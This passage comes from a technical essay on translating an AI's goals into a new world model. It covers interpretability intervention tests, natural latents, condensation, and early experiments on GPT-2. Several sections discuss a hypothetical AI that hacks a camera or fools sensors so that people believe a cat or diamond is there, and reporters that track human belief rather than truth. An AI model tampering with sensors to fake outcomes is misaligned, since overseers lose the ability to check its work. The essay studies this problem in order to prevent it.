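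The discovery adds to an earlier dispute that Sutter and colleagues review. Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention creates an illusion if it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a network's genuine representation of a concept may lie partly along such a direction. This reply is fair when both directions concern the same concept, but it doesn't help with gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English.

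### New inputs, random networks and wrong algorithms

Testing φ on new inputs can reveal that it has memorised its training data. In the sentence task, the flexible map's perfect score on the untrained model depended on the same names appearing in training and testing. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for each in their 2025 experiments, the map failed on the untrained model but still scored 100% on the trained one. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. These results are much better evidence that the trained model contains the variable.

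But testing on new inputs did not expose the flexible map in the pairs task, where it scored over 80% on untrained networks with items that weren't used to fit it. A comment on the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that no finite set of tests can be enough without further assumptions. Given a network that matches an algorithm on inputs 1 to n, one can define another that behaves the same on those inputs but breaks the match on input n + 1.

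Researchers can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high, the fit probably comes from φ rather than from anything the network learned. This control takes little compute, and it would have exposed the eight-layer map. It is less suited to parasite features, which can exploit directions that exist because of training. A better test for those is to score algorithms that the trained network almost certainly doesn't use, such as a carry that changes the answer by 7. If they score as well as the plausible algorithm, its score is weak evidence that the network uses it.

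Another option is to penalize φ for its complexity. The sentence task offers some support for this, because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned. But researchers had already argued about the same trade-off for probes, small classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations. They proposed several ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity but never agreed on one. The penalty should also cover the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, which is accurate but not very useful.

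A penalty on complex maps from a goal's concept to the new world model may favour a map to what people will believe, rather than to what the concept refers to. Christiano and colleagues found the same weakness in their penalty on complex reporters.

### Looking for the diamond

How much evidence a passed intervention test provides therefore depends on which maps the researchers allowed. Suppose they want to find the part of a network that represents whether a diamond is in a vault. A score of 99% with an eight-layer map is almost no evidence that they have found it. The same score with a rotation is fairly good evidence that the network has such a variable and uses it, if the score holds for new kinds of vault and falls sharply for untrained networks and deliberately wrong algorithms.

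That variable may still be the wrong one. If the camera shows what really happened in both the base and the source, a rotation could instead isolate the variable for what people will believe, because copying either variable can change the network's answers in the same way. As with the human simulator, telling them apart requires a run with a hacked camera and a correct label.

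## Natural latents and the conditions under which a concept must carry over

A flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network that gives the right answers, so such a match is weak evidence about the network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask which concepts every model with the right predictions must determine, whatever else it contains.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob. In goal transfer, Alice has the old model, in which someone stated the goal, and Bob has the new one. Both agents assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observables with latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. If Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, that function is a correspondence, and any goal that depends only on Λᴬ can carry over to Bob's model.

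### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).

A latent variable is redundant if each observable determines it without help from the other, so that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of the gas gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates, because once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from the positions and speeds of those in the other. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees is redundant too, but it does not mediate, because the chunks also share a more exact temperature.

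The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Once Bob's latent is fixed at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary. If each were "yes" half the time, for example, they would disagree half the time. So each value of Bob's latent goes with exactly one value of Alice's, which makes Alice's latent a function of Bob's.

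The argument also gives a method for the translation. Given the value of Bob's latent, we use Bob's model to generate an X₁ that fits it, then apply f₁ to that X₁. In the exact case, every X₁ that Bob's model could generate from that value gives the same answer.

### When Alice can be sure

Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and Bob may use any latent that also mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of a translation exactly when her latent is also redundant. The theorem above shows that redundancy is enough.

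Redundancy is necessary because Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob may use X₁ itself, since X₁ is constant once we know it and is therefore independent of X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. It can therefore be computed from either variable alone, which makes it redundant.

Whether a concept is certain to translate therefore depends on redundancy. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter pointed out that mediation has to be assumed separately, because a constant also translates into every model but is useless. Mediation also makes the concept unique, in the sense that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

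We can apply the theorem to the diamond maximiser. Suppose someone cuts a lump of an unknown element in two and runs chemical tests on both halves. If the tests on either half alone can identify the element, and the remaining measurement errors are independent, then the element is a natural latent. Any later theory that gives the same predictions and explains why the halves behave alike must determine which element it is, whether or not the theory has a type number for carbon. The guarantee covers only what the tests can detect, so if they cannot tell carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, the theorem doesn't settle which of them the goal refers to.

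"Determine" also has a weak sense here. If X₁ is one photograph and Bob's latent is a copy of it, the latent determines whether the photograph shows a cat, but only in the sense that the photograph itself does. Bob need not have a variable for cats, and someone still has to work out f₁. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents separately, because a natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

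### Two batches of a thousand flips

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures error by entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08. Let ε_red be the largest entropy left in Alice's latent after seeing either observable alone, and ε_med the number of bits that the observables still share once we know Bob's latent. Then

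H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂, and the latent of interest is the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent given the coin's exact bias, so the bias mediates perfectly and ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly determines it too, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up about 6% of the possibilities, and for them the first batch's median is almost equally likely to be heads or tails. If the second batch has 600 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads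 too.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two batches' errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of the errors is zero. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is somewhat loose.

By contrast, no finite batch of flips can determine a coin's exact bias. For example, 1,000 flips of a fair coin leave an uncertainty of roughly 0.03 in either direction. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) measures how much a second batch adds once we have seen the first. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. The gain is the same however long the batches are, so using longer batches never makes the second one redundant.

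So a goal of collecting coins that favour heads would carry over into almost any adequate model, except for coins very near the boundary. A goal of collecting coins whose bias is exactly 0.5 might not carry over, because Bob could use the first batch as the latent and predict everything Alice can, but nobody could recover the exact bias from that batch.

The median is not a natural latent either, because it fails the other condition. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. A rounded bias falls in between. Finer rounding explains more of what the batches share but makes the value harder to determine from one batch. When Wentworth and Lorell call the bias of a die approximately natural, they are best understood as meaning an estimate of this kind. They also advise treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each, since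 their error bound grows with the number of observables.

### What noise does to the exact conditions

Exact natural latents are very fragile. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026), X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it, so the result of the flip is an exact natural latent. If a fresh flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two observables still share 0.955 bits, down from 1, but no informative latent is redundant any more.

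Heads can occur with heads, so f₁(heads) = f₂(heads). Heads can now also occur with tails, so f₁(heads) = f₂(tails). Tails can occur with tails, so f₁(tails) = f₂(tails). All four values are therefore equal, and the latent is constant, however rare the mismatches are.

Allowing small errors helps, but there is a limit to how small both can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* works this out for two observables that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, such as noisy measurements from two cameras in one room. It uses a gentler test of redundancy, the amount that one view adds about the latent once we have the other. If the latent leaves a correlation of r unexplained, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least

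½ log₂ [(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)].

A latent that explains everything has r = 0, and its error approaches half a bit as the views become nearly identical. The error drops to zero only when the views are exactly identical. For nearly identical views, balancing the two kinds of error brings both down to about 0.21 bits, and no latent can do better.

This limit applies to concepts that must explain everything the two views have in common. It matters less for a goal, which needs redundancy but not mediation. For example, which side of a coin comes up more often leaves most of what the views have in common unexplained, but it still carries over with an uncertainty of 0.04 bits.

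Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent approximately passes the weaker redundancy test, some other latent passes the strict one almost as well, but the proof had a fatal flaw. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood also found a mistake in related work, which Lorell repaired in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) by using a different measure of error. The general question was still open in July 2026.

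*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* shows that two latents are always available under the strict test. One is a copy of an observable, which works well when the observables are nearly the same, and the other is a constant, which works well when they are nearly independent. In a numerical search over one family of distributions, the best strict latent never had more than about twice the total error of the best latent under the gentler test. If this bound held in general, it would settle the question, although copies and constants are not the kind of concepts researchers hoped to find.

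### When the predictions differ

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. An AI worth adopting usually predicts better than the model it replaces, so the theorem's result needs to hold even when their predictions differ slightly. Wentworth and Lorell showed that it doesn't in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Their counterexample is a wire that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the wire copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a measure de Blanc also used, is only about 50 bits. But the whole message is a natural latent for Alice and the natural latent is empty for Bob, each with an error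 of about a billionth of a bit, so their concepts differ by a million bits.

One commenter thought this was appropriate, since a small amount of evidence can properly change how someone divides up a system. Another said that the two agents live in very different worlds and that the divergence is a poor measure of how close they are. Both points seem fair for the wire, because a little observation would show whether it copies its input. If the first 100 bits out match the first 100 in, the odds in favour of copying rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than enough to overcome Bob's doubts.

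But the example does rule out the argument that if a superintelligence predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do, its concepts for that part would have to correspond approximately to theirs. A commenter suggested this in the discussion of *Natural Latents*. The reply was that the theorems don't always hold under approximate agreement, although a version based on program length does better. Wentworth and Lorell had also found a particular way of constructing latents that keeps them close when the predictions are close, but their bound gets worse as the number of observables grows.

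### A cat on the screen and a cat in the room

Even with perfect agreement, people may value a concept that is not redundant. In the example of the camera that might show a fake cat, let X₁ be the left half of the picture and X₂ the right half. Suppose either half is enough to tell whether the picture shows a cat, and that the other details of the two halves are independent given whether it does. Then "a cat is shown" is an exact natural latent.

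"A cat is there" is not, because a fake can fill both halves. If Alice assigns the same probabilities as the human in Christiano's example, where 1% of camera feeds show a fake cat, the errors are as follows.

| Concept | Bits the halves still share | Uncertainty after seeing one half |
|---|---|---|
| **A cat is shown** | 0 | 0 |
| **A cat is there** | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The necessity half of the theorem implies that some perfectly adequate model doesn't determine whether a cat is there. For example, Bob's only latent could be "a cat is shown". His model would predict every picture as well as Alice's does, but no function of its latent could distinguish real cats from fake ones.

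The approximate theorem causes a different problem. An error of 0.07 bits is small, barely more than the error for Carol's median, so a search that tolerated errors of up to 0.1 bits would accept "a cat is there" as a natural latent. It would also accept "a cat is shown". Each of these concepts determines the other to within 0.07 bits, so the search could not distinguish them.

They are nearly the same only while fakes are rare. The errors are averages over the situations that Alice expects before anyone acts on the goal. If the AI hacks the camera as often as it fetches a real cat, half of the cat pictures are fake, and a cat picture leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether there is a cat in the room. Armstrong's measure of an imperfect correspondence, L, had the same weakness.

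The method for translating a redundant concept is to predict an observation from Bob's latent and then work out what Alice would conclude from it, which is what the human simulator does. This gives the right answer for a redundant concept because nothing beyond the observation matters. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for exactly those concepts that a human simulator would also get right, so it does not cover the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues.

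Observables from sensors that fail for different reasons favour the concept people care about. Suppose a pressure mat in the room replaces one half of the picture, the camera and the mat are each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a cat is present half the time, "a cat is there" now mediates exactly, and either device leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. "A cat is shown" is now the worse candidate, because the mat leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about what is on the screen. An AI that can fool both sensors at once removes this advantage, because the concept they share is then "the sensors report a cat".

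The observables could be two parts of the cat instead of sensor readings, and the cat's presence would again be redundant. But Alice and Bob would then need to know in advance which variables in their models stand for those parts. Demski notes in *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) that theories of this kind start by assuming that a few variables already correspond. These variables are the anchors, and so is the agreement on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. The anchors don't help identify the coin under the cup at the end of de Blanc's corridor, because the coin affects no observable.

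In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth presented the theory as a bridge between a network's model and a human's, and connected it with the pointers problem. A commenter on *Natural Latents* suggested how this might work in practice. An AI with a mediating latent could gather evidence about some future observables, and people could read the redundant concept they care about from the AI's latent before seeing those observables. The commenter added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Wentworth and Lorell agreed, and warned that gathering evidence could also make the two sets of predictions disagree.

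### Condensation

A natural latent is a single concept, but a world model contains many concepts at different levels. Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat introduced in 2025, covers whole systems of concepts. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

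Keeping the amount of fetched text low for every set of questions requires storing shared information in separate notebooks. Ordinary compression instead shortens the whole record and may leave it unreadable until someone unpacks all of it.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then three words are drawn independently from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. There are three questions, one for each word, about which word was drawn. One way to answer them is to store each word whole, which takes 2 bits per word. A better way is to store the topic once, tagged with all three questions, and then one more bit for each word. A third way tags the topic with only the questions about words 2 and 3, so the notebook for word 1 has to store that word whole. The table shows how many bits the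 clerk fetches.

| Notebooks | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each word whole** | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Topic tagged with all three words** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Topic tagged with words 2 and 3** | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Least possible** | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A condensation is perfect if it reaches the minimum for every set of questions. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives two conditions that determine whether it does. The answer to any one of the questions in a notebook's tags must be enough to recover that notebook's contents, and the notebooks must satisfy a particular pattern of conditional independence. These conditions are closely related to redundancy and mediation.

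Eisenstat's main theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same questions. For any set of those questions, the notebooks in one condensation whose tags include every question in the set together determine the corresponding notebooks in the other, and vice versa. In the three-word example, any perfect condensation must therefore contain the topic.

The theorem does not guarantee that individual notebooks match. Suppose one clerk's notebook for word 1 records whether the word is in the pair "cat, hammer" or the pair "dog, saw", while another's records whether it is in "cat, saw" or "dog, hammer". Both systems are perfect, but neither notebook can be worked out from the other without the topic. Translating a goal that depends on one of these concepts would therefore also require the concepts around it, such as the topic.

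For condensations that are only nearly perfect, a more general theorem bounds how much of a concept's information can end up in neighbouring concepts. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result, the case where a single latent variable contains all the information the observables share.

Demski lists several limits. For some data, no condensation comes close to perfect. The theory counts only the text that clerks fetch and ignores how hard they must think to use it. Its results also depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, which Demski finds hard to justify except by the results.

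Camera images are a particularly difficult case. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat imagines a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's position and others for its branches. Recovering a latent from part of the picture requires a well-spread sample of points, and the tree may be hard to place if the sample leaves out a large branch. But the theorem works best when the concept of the tree can be recovered without the branch. These two requirements conflict unless the tree and branch are very different in size, and Eisenstat suspects that many visual scenes have no condensation strong enough to give one-to-one matches.

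Two models may still match in a weaker sense when their variables don't correspond one to one. Suppose two people summarise the same random walk by recording its position at a few moments, then at moments in between, and so on. If they choose different moments, no entry in one summary equals an entry in the other, but each can be estimated well from a few entries in the other summary. A goal could similarly be translated into a function of several new variables, though the translation would be less exact and harder to check.

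The questions work as anchors because both systems of notebooks use the same list of them to tag their contents. The list can include questions about things nobody observes directly, such as "Is a cat there?" Adding that question would make the concept of a cat carry over only if both agents already understood the question in the same way, and whether they do is the original problem.

### Condensation in language models

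Kirchner has begun testing condensation on real networks by using its score to compare methods that look for concepts in a network's activations. The methods included a sparse autoencoder, which finds many directions in the activations, only a few of which are meant to be active at once, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner tagged each method's concepts with the positions in the text that they carried information about.

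On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It did best when its features were active 15% of the time, exactly as often as the hidden concepts were true. On the openings of children's stories, processed by the language model GPT-2 small, the autoencoder again came first and random directions last.

The ranking of the methods changed on a task in which the model saw five random words and then the first word again. The shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. The autoencoder split this concept into separate detectors for single words, and principal component analysis scored better with coarser divisions. On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suggests that positions in a random window may be the wrong observables for finding concepts in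 ordinary text.

These results show that the score responds sensibly to how a method divides up its concepts. Kirchner acknowledges that they don't test the theorem, which would require checking whether two representations with good scores agree with each other. A simple first step would be to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and compare their best concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell rely on broader evidence that minds converge. Children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings, and researchers can often successfully merge parts of different neural networks. But these minds also share much of their experience. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that AI systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, rather than on an objective list of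 what exists. That kind of convergence may be enough for a goal about cats. It gives less reason to expect a shared concept when an AI learns from instruments that no person has used, or finds ways to produce observations absent from its training data.
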